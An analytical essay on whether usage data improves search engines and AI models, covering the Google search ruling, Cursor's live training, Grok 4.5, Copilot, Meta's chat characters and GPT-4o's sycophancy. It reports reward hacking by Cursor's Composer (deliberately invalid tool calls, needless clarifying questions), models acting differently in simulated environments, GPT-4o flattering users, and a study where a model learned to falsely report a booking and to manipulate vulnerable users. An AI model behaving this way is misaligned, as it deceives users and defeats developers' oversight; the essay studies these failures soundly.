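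The researchers describe this part as speculative. It depends on an imprecise estimate of how users respond to quality, although data sharing still had only minor effects when they assumed the strongest response consistent with the experiment. They also left out word of mouth, which would strengthen the loop, and any attempt by Google to protect its advantage, which would weaken it. Microsoft supplied the logs, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had done litigation consulting for Google.

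Klein and colleagues think data sharing is necessary for competition in search, though probably not sufficient. As evidence, they cite Bing's integration of ChatGPT in February 2023, which they treat as a huge investment in the algorithm. Global market shares hardly changed over the following year and a half. That could mean that a better algorithm can't make up for having less data, or that most Google users never try Bing, in which case its share would have stayed low whatever Microsoft had improved, including its data. Google's history also counts against the claim that sharing is necessary. It began to win users from Yahoo with a ranking method based on links, and by Klein and colleagues' account it started using click logs only in 2001.

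### The case against Google

The US government sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Judge Amit Mehta found that user data are an important input to the quality of a search engine and that Google had far more of them than anyone else. His opinion also showed the problem of rare queries on a much larger scale than at Cliqz. In one analysis of 3.7 million distinct phrases typed into Google or Bing, 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

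The opinion also noted that, according to Google's internal experiments, the company would lose little revenue even if its search quality dropped significantly. Data that improve quality are worth less to a firm whose users tolerate worse results. But Google was also spending about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices, and the searches this brought in produced data that improved results for rare queries. Usage could therefore improve Google's product even if better results were not the main reason people used it.

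To restore competition, the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser, end its default agreements and share data with rivals for ten years, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. In September 2025, Mehta instead let Google keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement, but not through exclusive contracts. He ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of the data in its search index and some data on how users interact with results, but no advertising data. The judgment runs for six years. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department cross-appealed in February.

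Going by the estimates of Allcott and colleagues, such an order would do little for Bing. A much smaller engine could gain more, particularly on rare queries, but only if the shared data included them. Sharing them may be difficult, because a very rare query can identify the person who typed it, and removing such queries to protect privacy would also remove the most useful records. The European Union already has a similar rule in the Digital Markets Act, which gives rival search engines the right to request query data from the largest firms.

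### How well does search predict language models?

If a hundred people search for the same phrase and most of them click the third link, a search engine can move that link to the top even if nobody knows why they preferred it. A language model can't learn this way. People rarely type the same long prompt twice, and the model writes a new answer each time, so there is no fixed item to promote. The developer instead has to adjust the model's weights and hope that what it learns from one prompt improves its answers to others.

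Usage data could be worth less for AI models than for search engines, because pre-training teaches a model about many obscure subjects before it has any users. A new AI developer therefore doesn't start as far behind on rare questions as the search engine Cliqz did. It is more likely to be behind on work that public text barely describes, such as how one insurer handles an unusual claim.

Usage data could also be worth more for language models than for search engines. In search, most of the measured gain comes from repeated queries, although Cliqz also used clicks from similar ones. If a language model learns to ask for a missing date before drafting a contract, it may do better on thousands of contracts that have little else in common. The value of usage data depends crucially on how far such lessons spread, which none of the search studies measures for a language model. The Amazon result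 suggests that records of apparently similar things may add nothing.

A click is also a better label than most reactions to a chatbot, because the searcher chose one link from several, whereas a chat user normally sees only one answer. Long user histories could make chat reactions more useful by helping developers tell which complaints reflect one user's tastes and which apply to everyone.

Search users responded weakly to better results, but companies that buy AI agents may respond more strongly. Search is free and a bad result wastes a few seconds, so people have little reason to compare engines. A company that pays for an AI agent may lose a day's work to one mistake, so it has good reason to test several products before it signs a contract. Still, given Bing's experience, a developer shouldn't assume that a better score will bring in more users.

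Code completion probably resembles search more than any other common use of language models does, because programmers accept or ignore each short suggestion within seconds.

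## Has use improved coding assistants?

A programmer who dislikes a line of AI-written code usually fixes it right away, in an editor that can record the change. Suppose she asks an agent to make an online shop round its prices to the nearest cent. The agent edits three files and runs the project's tests, which fail within seconds because one file now rounds twice. The agent fixes the error, the tests pass, and she rewrites one line before saving. Without asking her for feedback, the agent's developer now has a failed attempt, an automatic check that caught the fault, a better attempt and an expert's correction. Few other jobs leave such a record. A lawyer, for example, may copy a chatbot's draft contract into another program and learn years later whether a clause is enforceable.

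Use should improve a model most visibly at coding, but coding is also where a developer could most easily manage without it, because the features that make coding feedback easy to collect also make it easier to replace. Automatic tests work just as well without customers, and Jackson and colleagues think RL suits coding partly because a computer is much easier to simulate than, say, a robot's surroundings. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Cursor's Composer 2 model, said that Cursor buys no training environments from outside vendors. GitHub hosts a huge number of working projects, and a model can install one and practise in it.

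### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab model tries to predict the programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, which is why it handles so many requests. The next edit is often impossible to predict, and a good model should then suggest nothing. One solution is to filter suggestions separately. Jain describes a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot used a small statistical model to score each suggestion. The score was based on 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%.

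Cursor instead used live RL on users' acceptances and rejections to train the Tab model itself to withhold some suggestions. Unlike the simplified rule with its 25% threshold, the real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

In September 2025, Jain reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes and programmers typed as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

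With the new model, programmers had fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore. Grab, a ride-hailing company whose engineers use Cursor, puts the industry's average acceptance rate at 30%. At that rate, programmers would accept 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions and reject 70. The new model would make 79 suggestions, of which they would accept about 30 and reject 49. A stricter filter would also have raised the acceptance rate, but it would have hidden some good suggestions along with the bad ones. So the new model must be better at telling good suggestions from bad ones or better at writing good ones, but we can't tell which from these figures.

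Jain doesn't give either model's acceptance rate. A 28% rise usually means a relative increase, which would take a rate of 50%, around what Grab reports for its own, to 64%. An increase of 28 percentage points would take it to 78%. Jain also doesn't say how long the comparison lasted, whether it was an A/B test, or whether Cursor changed anything else about the model. Because Cursor also rewarded acceptance, the increase doesn't establish that programmers finished their work sooner.

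However, the better model yields less feedback per user because it shows programmers fewer suggestions to accept or reject.

### Live training for a coding agent

By March 2026, Cursor was applying the same approach to Composer, its model for coding agents. An agent may take 50 steps to complete a request, and the developer can't tell from a single key press whether the result was good.

Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor updates its model in a cycle of about five hours. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, and the training system converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and updates the weights. Cursor then runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, its own collection of coding tasks, and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse at anything. The short cycle keeps the data almost fully on-policy,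 but the rewards are so noisy that each update still needs a large batch.

They report these results from A/B testing of Composer 1.5 behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

If the two versions differed only in their live training, this directly supports the claim that use improves a model. The gains are small, though. The percentage change in latency must be relative, because latency is a length of time, and the other two percentages in the table are probably relative too. If 80% of edits stayed in the codebase before, about 82% would now. If 10% of follow-up messages expressed dissatisfaction before, about 9.7% would now. If the table instead gave percentage points, dissatisfaction would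 fall from 10% to 6.9%, which users would be far more likely to notice.

Changes this small could still be real. With these assumed starting rates and the usual standards for an A/B test, Cursor would need about 7,500 edits per version to detect the first change and about 144,000 messages per version to detect the second, which its traffic should easily supply. Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error, nor how many training cycles separated the two versions or how long they took. If one day of live training produced these gains and the next could produce as much again, Composer would soon be a very different product, whereas if the gains took two months and then stopped, live training would be only a minor refinement.

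The measures also overlap. Users who wait less may complain less, so some of the fall in dissatisfaction could come from speed. The share of edits that survive can also rise if the agent stops attempting difficult ones. To rule this out, the table would need to include how often the agent made an edit, and Cursor had good reason to worry about that rate.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the developer meant to reward. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training.

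Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. The training system discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. RL can teach this even though a discarded example earns no reward. On a hard task, genuine attempts usually fail, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so other actions become more likely, including the invalid call, which is never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls in the data and treating them as failures.

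In the subtler case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and a question contains no edit to penalise. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she doesn't. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept earns −0.2 on average, while a question earns 0, so the agent does better by asking even when the request is clear. The Tab model can also earn 0 by doing nothing, which is often what the programmer wants, but someone who has told an agent to fix a bug wants an edit.

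Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but did not publish the new formula.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and each hack acts as a bug report. These cases support only part of that. A user whose agent sent a broken call was presumably annoyed, but the training system had discarded the example, so her annoyance couldn't affect the reward. In the other case, engineers found the problem only by watching the rate of editing. Users' complaints can correct a model only if the reward reflects them, and until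 someone repairs the reward, customers are using the worse agent.

A related weakness of simulations, according to Cassano, is that a model can sometimes detect that it is in an artificial environment and will then try tricks it wouldn't use in the real product. Live training removes that problem, but it means experimenting on customers.

### How much of Composer comes from live use?

Most of Composer 2's training happened before it had any users. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that it began as Kimi 2.5, an open model with a trillion weights. Cursor trained Kimi further on a large amount of code, then ran large-scale RL on simulated tasks. The model needed all of this training before it was good enough for live training.

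Cassano called live RL "pretty inefficient" in its current form. Each update uses a large batch from the current version, so expensive chips sit idle while users respond. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, added that the model can make 16 or 128 attempts at the same request in a simulated task. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the task is feasible and the other four were bad attempts. With a real customer, the model gets one attempt, and if it fails, the developer can't easily tell whether the attempt was bad or the request was impossible. A failed simulation also uses up only some computing time.

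Live training of coding assistants also has a cold-start problem. Cassano pointed out that it can improve a good model but not create one, and Dzhulgakov compared it to the cherry on top. The small gains in Cursor's A/B table fit this description, though Cassano hopes for larger gains eventually.

The loop may also slow down as the agent improves. Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and get user feedback every few hours or less often. Cassano expects to lengthen the training cycle again for this reason. Feedback on a finished job should be clearer than feedback on one edit, but there will be less of it.

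Cursor can use its records for more than live RL. The podcast's host suggested that Cursor's position gave it enough coding data to train at almost the scale of pre-training, and Cassano agreed. A much larger model was soon trained on data at that scale.

### Cursor's data and Grok 4.5

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI lab xAI in February 2026. In April it signed a partnership with Cursor under which it would either invest $10 billion or buy the company for $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*. In June SpaceX chose to buy Cursor, paying in stock, and the deal took effect on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

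The price doesn't show what the usage data alone were worth, because SpaceX also got a team and a popular product at a time when its AI business, now called SpaceXAI, had few corporate customers. In its statement on the deal, Cursor emphasised the access it would gain to a very large number of AI chips. Cassano had earlier put Cursor's own supply in the tens of thousands, compared with millions at the big labs.

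The companies released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, before the purchase closed. They describe the role of Cursor's data differently. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states near the top that training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" on how users interact with code and software tools. A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) mentions "supplemental training" on anonymised Cursor workflow data to improve coding and agentic performance. The card's main text describes pre-training on public data, internally generated data and other data to which SpaceXAI had secured rights.

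Both descriptions could be accurate, since a training stage can supplement the main pre-training and still be very large. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* also uses the phrase "supplemental training run", for a stage before fine-tuning and RL that gave them a stronger foundation. Neither company gives the total number of training tokens, so outsiders can't work out what share came from Cursor.

The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much feedback the data contained. Opening a 2,000-line file may add 20,000 tokens to an agent's record, while the user's reply that it was the wrong file adds fewer than ten. Cursor says the data let the model learn from existing software as well as from interactions between developers and agents. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing more code, which is industrial data, rather than from users' reactions to AI. Cursor also offers models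 from other companies, and it doesn't say whether the records included those models' answers. If they did, Grok may have learned partly by imitating them.

### Grok's test results

In outside tests, Grok 4.5 was competitive with strong models but not generally the best. It scored 51.2% in Mercor's run of APEX-SWE, a test of realistic software engineering, compared with 47.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 54.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

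The ranking of Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE, where an agent has to resolve problems in real codebases, changed with the setup. On the first version, Grok scored 62.0% and Opus 55.8%, each in its own developer's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. On version 1.1, with both in the same simple harness, Grok scored 53.0% and Opus 59.0%. Part of Grok's earlier advantage may have come from its harness, though the benchmark had also changed.

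Its successors scored higher. Cursor reports that Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, and the technology site tbreak gives the score as 61. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compares the two later versions on several tests:

| Test | Type of work | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 65.2% | 71.0% |
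| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks lasting hours | 20.3% | 37.6% |
| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 53.0% | 64.0% |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 48.5% | 56.7% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 15.8% | 19.6% |

These scores come from the launch announcement, so they are weaker evidence than independent test results. But they rose in clinical reasoning and electrical engineering as well as in coding, which suggests that much of the improvement was general. Cursor's explanation also suggests this. It says Grok 4.7 has a new, larger base model and had a longer RL run with more problems that take many hours. It attributes Grok 4.6's improvement to a longer supplemental run, data generated by other models, a better training recipe, and practice examples rewritten by Grok 4.5. Cursor doesn't credit new records from users in either announcement.

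Cursor's data were added between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, but the published comparison of those two models covers office work rather than coding. On GDPval-AA, which tests tasks such as writing reports and analyses, Grok 4.3 scored 1,085 and Grok 4.5 scored 1,535. If these scores work like chess ratings, judges would prefer the newer model's work about 93% of the time. The model card's coding tables leave out Grok 4.3, so they contain no before-and-after figure for the skill that Cursor's data were supposed to improve.

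CursorBench might have provided a fair test, but Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. This gave the model an advantage on the benchmark, presumably because it had already seen some of the code. Cursor couldn't say how large the advantage was, so it left the results out and removed the snapshot from the data for later models. The accident also shows that as developers train on more real work, it becomes harder to find real work the model hasn't seen to use in a fair test.

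### The missing ablation

Even a clean before-and-after score wouldn't isolate the effect of Cursor's data, because too much else changed. Grok 4.5 is in a different size class from Cursor's previous model, Composer 2.5, and was trained on scientific and office work as well as code. SpaceXAI supplied the computing power from the same pool it leases to Anthropic and Google, as Axios' *Scoop* reports. The training environments were also new. Cursor's engineers specified problems and ways to check the answers, then had large groups of agents build and test the environments. Cursor estimates that some would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

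Separating these influences would require an ablation, in which researchers retrain a model with one ingredient removed and everything else unchanged. Neither Cursor nor SpaceXAI has published one for the Cursor data. Simply comparing Grok 4.5 with a copy trained without these trillions of tokens would overstate the benefit of the Cursor data, because the copy would also have had less training, and a model usually improves with more tokens of reasonable quality from any source.

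A better design would train the copy on the same number of tokens from public code and simulated agent sessions. The difference between the two models would then show what Cursor's records add beyond the best available substitute. Another copy could train on Cursor's records without the users' replies and corrections. If it did as well as the full version, the records would mainly have been useful as a large collection of code and agent work, and the users' feedback would have added little.

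Running this experiment on a full-size model would be extremely expensive, but a smaller model would be good enough for a first answer. The researchers would have to test all the copies on code that isn't in any of the training data. Either company may well have run a similar experiment internally, but neither has published a result. They might want to keep a large effect secret from competitors, or be embarrassed by a small one so soon after a $60 billion purchase.

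### What GitHub achieved without live feedback

GitHub's work on Copilot gives a rough idea of how far a developer can get by other means. Copilot's next edit suggestions are a close equivalent of Cursor Tab. GitHub first tried to train a model for them on its own pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model performed worse than an ordinary language model. It rarely edited unfinished code and often suggested no change.

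A pull request contains only the finished change, not the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts, or the moments when it would have been best to suggest nothing. So GitHub recorded volunteers inside the company as they edited code, and a model trained on these recordings was the first to beat the ordinary models. A small set of carefully chosen recordings worked better than a larger, less selective one. GitHub then added reinforcement learning, with rewards from a large reasoning model that graded each suggestion against written criteria. Engineers kept revising these criteria as they found new kinds of unhelpful edits.

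GitHub published A/B results for three releases in 2025, each compared with the version then in use. The last column multiplies the first two changes to estimate how many suggestions programmers accepted for the same amount of editing.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
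| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The results of GitHub's November release closely resemble those of Cursor's new Tab model, which made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Cursor trained on the reactions of a very large number of users, while GitHub used volunteers' recordings, a model as grader and artificial examples from larger models. This isn't a fair comparison, because the two products started from different places and a model with poor judgement has more room to improve. GitHub also made its suggestions faster, which may have raised its acceptance rate. Still, there is no sign in these results that live feedback produced a larger gain than GitHub's substitutes did.

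Customers still helped GitHub in ways that didn't involve training on their reactions. In the spring, they complained about getting too many suggestions, and GitHub made the model offer them less often. The company uses A/B tests on customers to make the final choice between versions. Over the summer, it tested nearly thirty candidates and found none good enough to replace the May release. A developer with no users could have copied much of the training method, but it would have had to guess which version programmers would prefer.

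GitHub also improved Copilot's older completion model, which continues the code at the cursor, using public code, artificial examples and RL. It reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and, more convincingly, a 20% increase in characters that programmers accepted and kept. Leaving live users out of the reward didn't prevent reward hacking. An early version favoured long completions and padded them with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

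GitHub has nevertheless moved towards training on usage data. It first used records of Microsoft employees' use of Copilot, and it reports "meaningful improvements" as a result, including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures. On 24 April 2026, it began using data from individual customers who hadn't opted out, though not from customers on its business plans. GitHub expects these customers' more varied work to help with a wider range of tasks than the employees' records can, which is plausible, since one company's programmers share many tools and habits.

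GitHub could also easily test this, because it already trains dozens of candidate models a month and compares the best of them on real requests. It could add a matched pair, one trained with customers' data and one without. Neither GitHub nor Cursor has published figures on whether better suggestions lead programmers to use the product more.

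## Does feedback from chat users improve a model or teach it to please?

Meta has published figures on whether people use a chat model more as it improves. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven versions mainly with its own staff and paid annotators. It opened the characters to the public in July 2024 and released eight more versions by March 2025, testing each for a week against the model then in use.

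The A/B tests measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with a character at all, and depth is how much people engaged over the week, counting only those who engaged. An asterisk marks changes significant at the 5% level.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | September 2024 | +1.7%* | +1.4% |
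| V10 | September 2024 | +2.1%* | +3.8%* |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.5%* | +18.2%* |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9%* |
| V13 | January 2025 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* |
| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* |
| V15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0%* |

Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, which is a strong record. Nie and colleagues write that seven improved both, but in their own figures the seven that improved breadth are not the same seven that improved depth. If every gain had lasted, breadth would have risen by about 21% over the eight versions and depth by about 74%. These totals are probably too high, because a one-week test can't separate lasting interest from curiosity about something new.

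Some of the gains also had little to do with learning from users. V9 could draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% and accounted for that version's entire gain. V10 began to offer pictures unasked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of its gain. They also emphasise that the model got better at following a character's instructions, but most of that improvement came before the launch. The share of replies that broke the instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 7.5% in V7, and then to 5.8% in V8.

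### Users supplied the conversations, annotators the judgements

In each round, Meta filters logged conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. Trained annotators read some of these conversations, or chat with a character themselves, and choose the more engaging of two replies. Their choices train a reward model. Meta's models then write several replies to each sampled message, and the highest-scoring reply becomes a training example if it scores high enough. Meta mixes these examples with chats by staff, safety data, examples of using tools such as the image generator, fixes for particular failures, and the post-training data of Llama 3.1, the open model it started from. The paper doesn't give the proportions. Meta fine-tunes the model on this mix, then trains it with reinforcement learning, using the reward model as the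 main source of reward.

One experiment shows that the users' conversations mattered. The team trained two copies of the same model by RL, one on messages sent to the latest version and the other on messages sent to earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on the newer messages had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is close to the matched comparison that Cursor's data lacks, but it compares new usage data with old usage data rather than with no usage data.

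The annotators' judgements also became outdated quickly. A reward model trained on choices collected up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of September's test pairs but only 57.2% of October's, where guessing would get 50%. After training on October's choices as well, it picked the preferred reply in 72.1% of October's test pairs.

Meta also trained models to predict users' own signals, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes, but did not use these predictions in the RL reward. People tended to skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so rewarding it would favour long answers over useful questions. Like the hearts, a thumbs-up was often a friendly goodbye. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a model could predict ratings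 from the type of conversation without judging the reply. Meta used two of these signals, but only to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning.

Even the reward model trained on annotators' preferences failed when Meta optimised too hard against it. On users' conversations, it rated V12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, yet depth fell. On conversations with staff, V12 won only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. But V11 and V14, which were among the most successful versions, exceeded that ceiling on users' conversations, with 66.5% and 68.1%. The gap between a version's win rates on user and staff conversations looks like a better warning, because no other version fell below 49% with staff. Any such rule is still partly a guess, because there was only one clear failure.

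Training on logs can also amplify an earlier version's habits. In one test, the team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because a model tends to copy the style of the conversation so far.

### Is a more engaging model a better one?

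When people talk to a fictional character for fun, sending more messages is a reasonable sign that they enjoy it. Message count is a less reliable sign with an assistant, because the best reply may end the conversation and a long exchange may mean that the user had to repeat the question.

Engagement is also a poor guide to ability. V7 scored 50.5% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model of the same size, and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 86.0%. Meta was only trying to keep these skills at a decent level, but someone who saw only the engagement figures would not have known about the losses.

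A company that keeps thumbs-ups out of the reward can still push its model to please users if it chooses between versions by how often users return. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares this choice to a step of reinforcement learning, since the company keeps a change if users return more often and discards it otherwise. Choosing among a few dozen versions creates much less pressure than millions of automatic updates, but it affects every change the developers try, including those made for reasons other than retention.

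### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday the 27th and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the GPT‑4o update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably amplified the shift because users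 sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can be enough to make RL favor flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.76. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.76, and RL will keep training the model toward flattery. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no test that removed the ratings and left the other changes in place, so the exact contribution of the ratings is unknown.

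OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. According to *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the winning version had brought users back more often, and the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that it was too flattering. An A/B test scored by ratings and return visits is badly suited to catching flattery, because flattery pleases users.

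But deployment also exposed the problem within days. Users who had given a flattering answer a thumbs-up could recognise the pattern once they had seen many such answers and compared them in public.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction. With GPT-5, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*. But many users missed the old manner, and OpenAI later brought back a warmer tone. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was also aiming to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

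The *New York Times* identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't establish how often the chatbot caused the crisis, but they show why return visits are poor evidence that a chatbot is helping some users, since a person with a delusion may return constantly to a chatbot that confirms it.

### Learning which users to manipulate

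Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this kind of training could go. The researchers had a small Llama model that had already been safety-trained talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated its replies, the researchers trained the model on those ratings, and the cycle repeated.

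In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and rated it highly when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, it was doing so. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but its tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave the model lower ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip.

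The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions, encouraged the harmful behaviour in them, and gave the others sensible advice. This makes the problem hard to find, because a tester who tried the model with 50 users drawn at random would have a 36% chance of meeting no vulnerable user. The manipulative models also often scored no worse than the original on common tests for flattery and toxicity.

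Adding safety examples throughout training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved scores on safety tests, which could create false confidence. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, though the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

These results don't show how common the problem is among real users. The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harmful advice, and they wrote descriptions of vulnerable users that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Real users would give fainter signs of these traits. The experiment does show that sensible feedback from most users isn't enough reason for a developer to dismiss the risk.

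### Feedback in what people type

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations to see how often follow-up messages contain feedback. Some conversations came from WildChat and the others from a site where people compare chatbots. Feedback became more common as conversations went on, and very little of it was praise. On the comparison site, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback.

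People agreed fairly well on which messages were feedback, but GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used to detect feedback automatically, did much worse. Only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found 36% of all the feedback. If these scores cover the same messages that people labelled by hand, labelling every message as feedback would have done better, since about 83% of them were feedback.

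The researchers also tried the simplest use of feedback, making praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely, with the same training algorithm as Williams and colleagues. Of their two models, Vicuna barely changed on the easier test and got worse on the harder one. Mistral started much lower and improved in most comparisons, but it improved far more when it learned from a stronger model's answers to randomly chosen questions. Choosing questions that had drawn complaints gave no advantage on the harder test either.

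Letting the stronger model see the complaints lowered scores on the harder test. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that the test's questions are clear and complete, whereas training on complaints teaches a model to guess what users left unsaid. Such a model might better serve people who write vague requests but lose marks on the test for adding things nobody asked for.

### A small model that learns every night

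A single round of training can't show whether errors build up. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran a model with 0.6 billion weights in a simulated online shop, where it handled 30 requests a day. A simulated customer commented on each attempt, a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those overnight. Kongsilp completed 127 runs across this shop and a second setting, mainly varying the judge. The longest run lasted 365 simulated days.

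The table gives average scores out of 100 on requests that the model never practised. It started at about 13.

| Judge of each attempt | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's true score | 62–64 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model itself, after hearing the customer | 15–23 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model reading the customer's reaction, second version | 23 | – |
| The same, third version | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

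When the model judged its own work, it improved for about a week and then lost nearly everything. The separate reader never changed during a run, so the learner couldn't influence it. But in three of the second version's five runs, customers who got nothing thanked the model for trying and left, and the reader counted this as full approval. By the next day the score had fallen to between 0 and 3. One to three such mistakes on the first night were enough to cause the drop.

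The third version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells after a failure for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five runs reached 53–60 by day 14, and the fifth collapsed after a single wrong lesson. The four then declined to 9–22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons came from failures. They had about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the runs judged by the true score. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline, since some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

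The shop is a crude test. Nearly all of the improvement was in learning to complete a purchase. When the true score served as feedback, the model completed a purchase on 19% of requests at first and 99% after two weeks, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. The test also differs from training at a large developer, which uses so many records that one user's polite farewell after a failure hardly matters. But if users are generally polite about failure, collecting more records does not remove the error.

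In the second setting, a customer service test, the customers couldn't see the database that showed whether their request had been carried out. The third version of the reader correctly classified them as satisfied, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures, with mistakes such as charging the wrong payment method. After 30 days of this training, a larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, completed only 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%.

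### What users cannot judge

Suppose a model succeeds at a share *s* of its tasks, and users approve of a share *h* of the successes and *f* of the failures. Then the share of approved attempts that really succeeded is

*s* × *h* / (*s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *f*).

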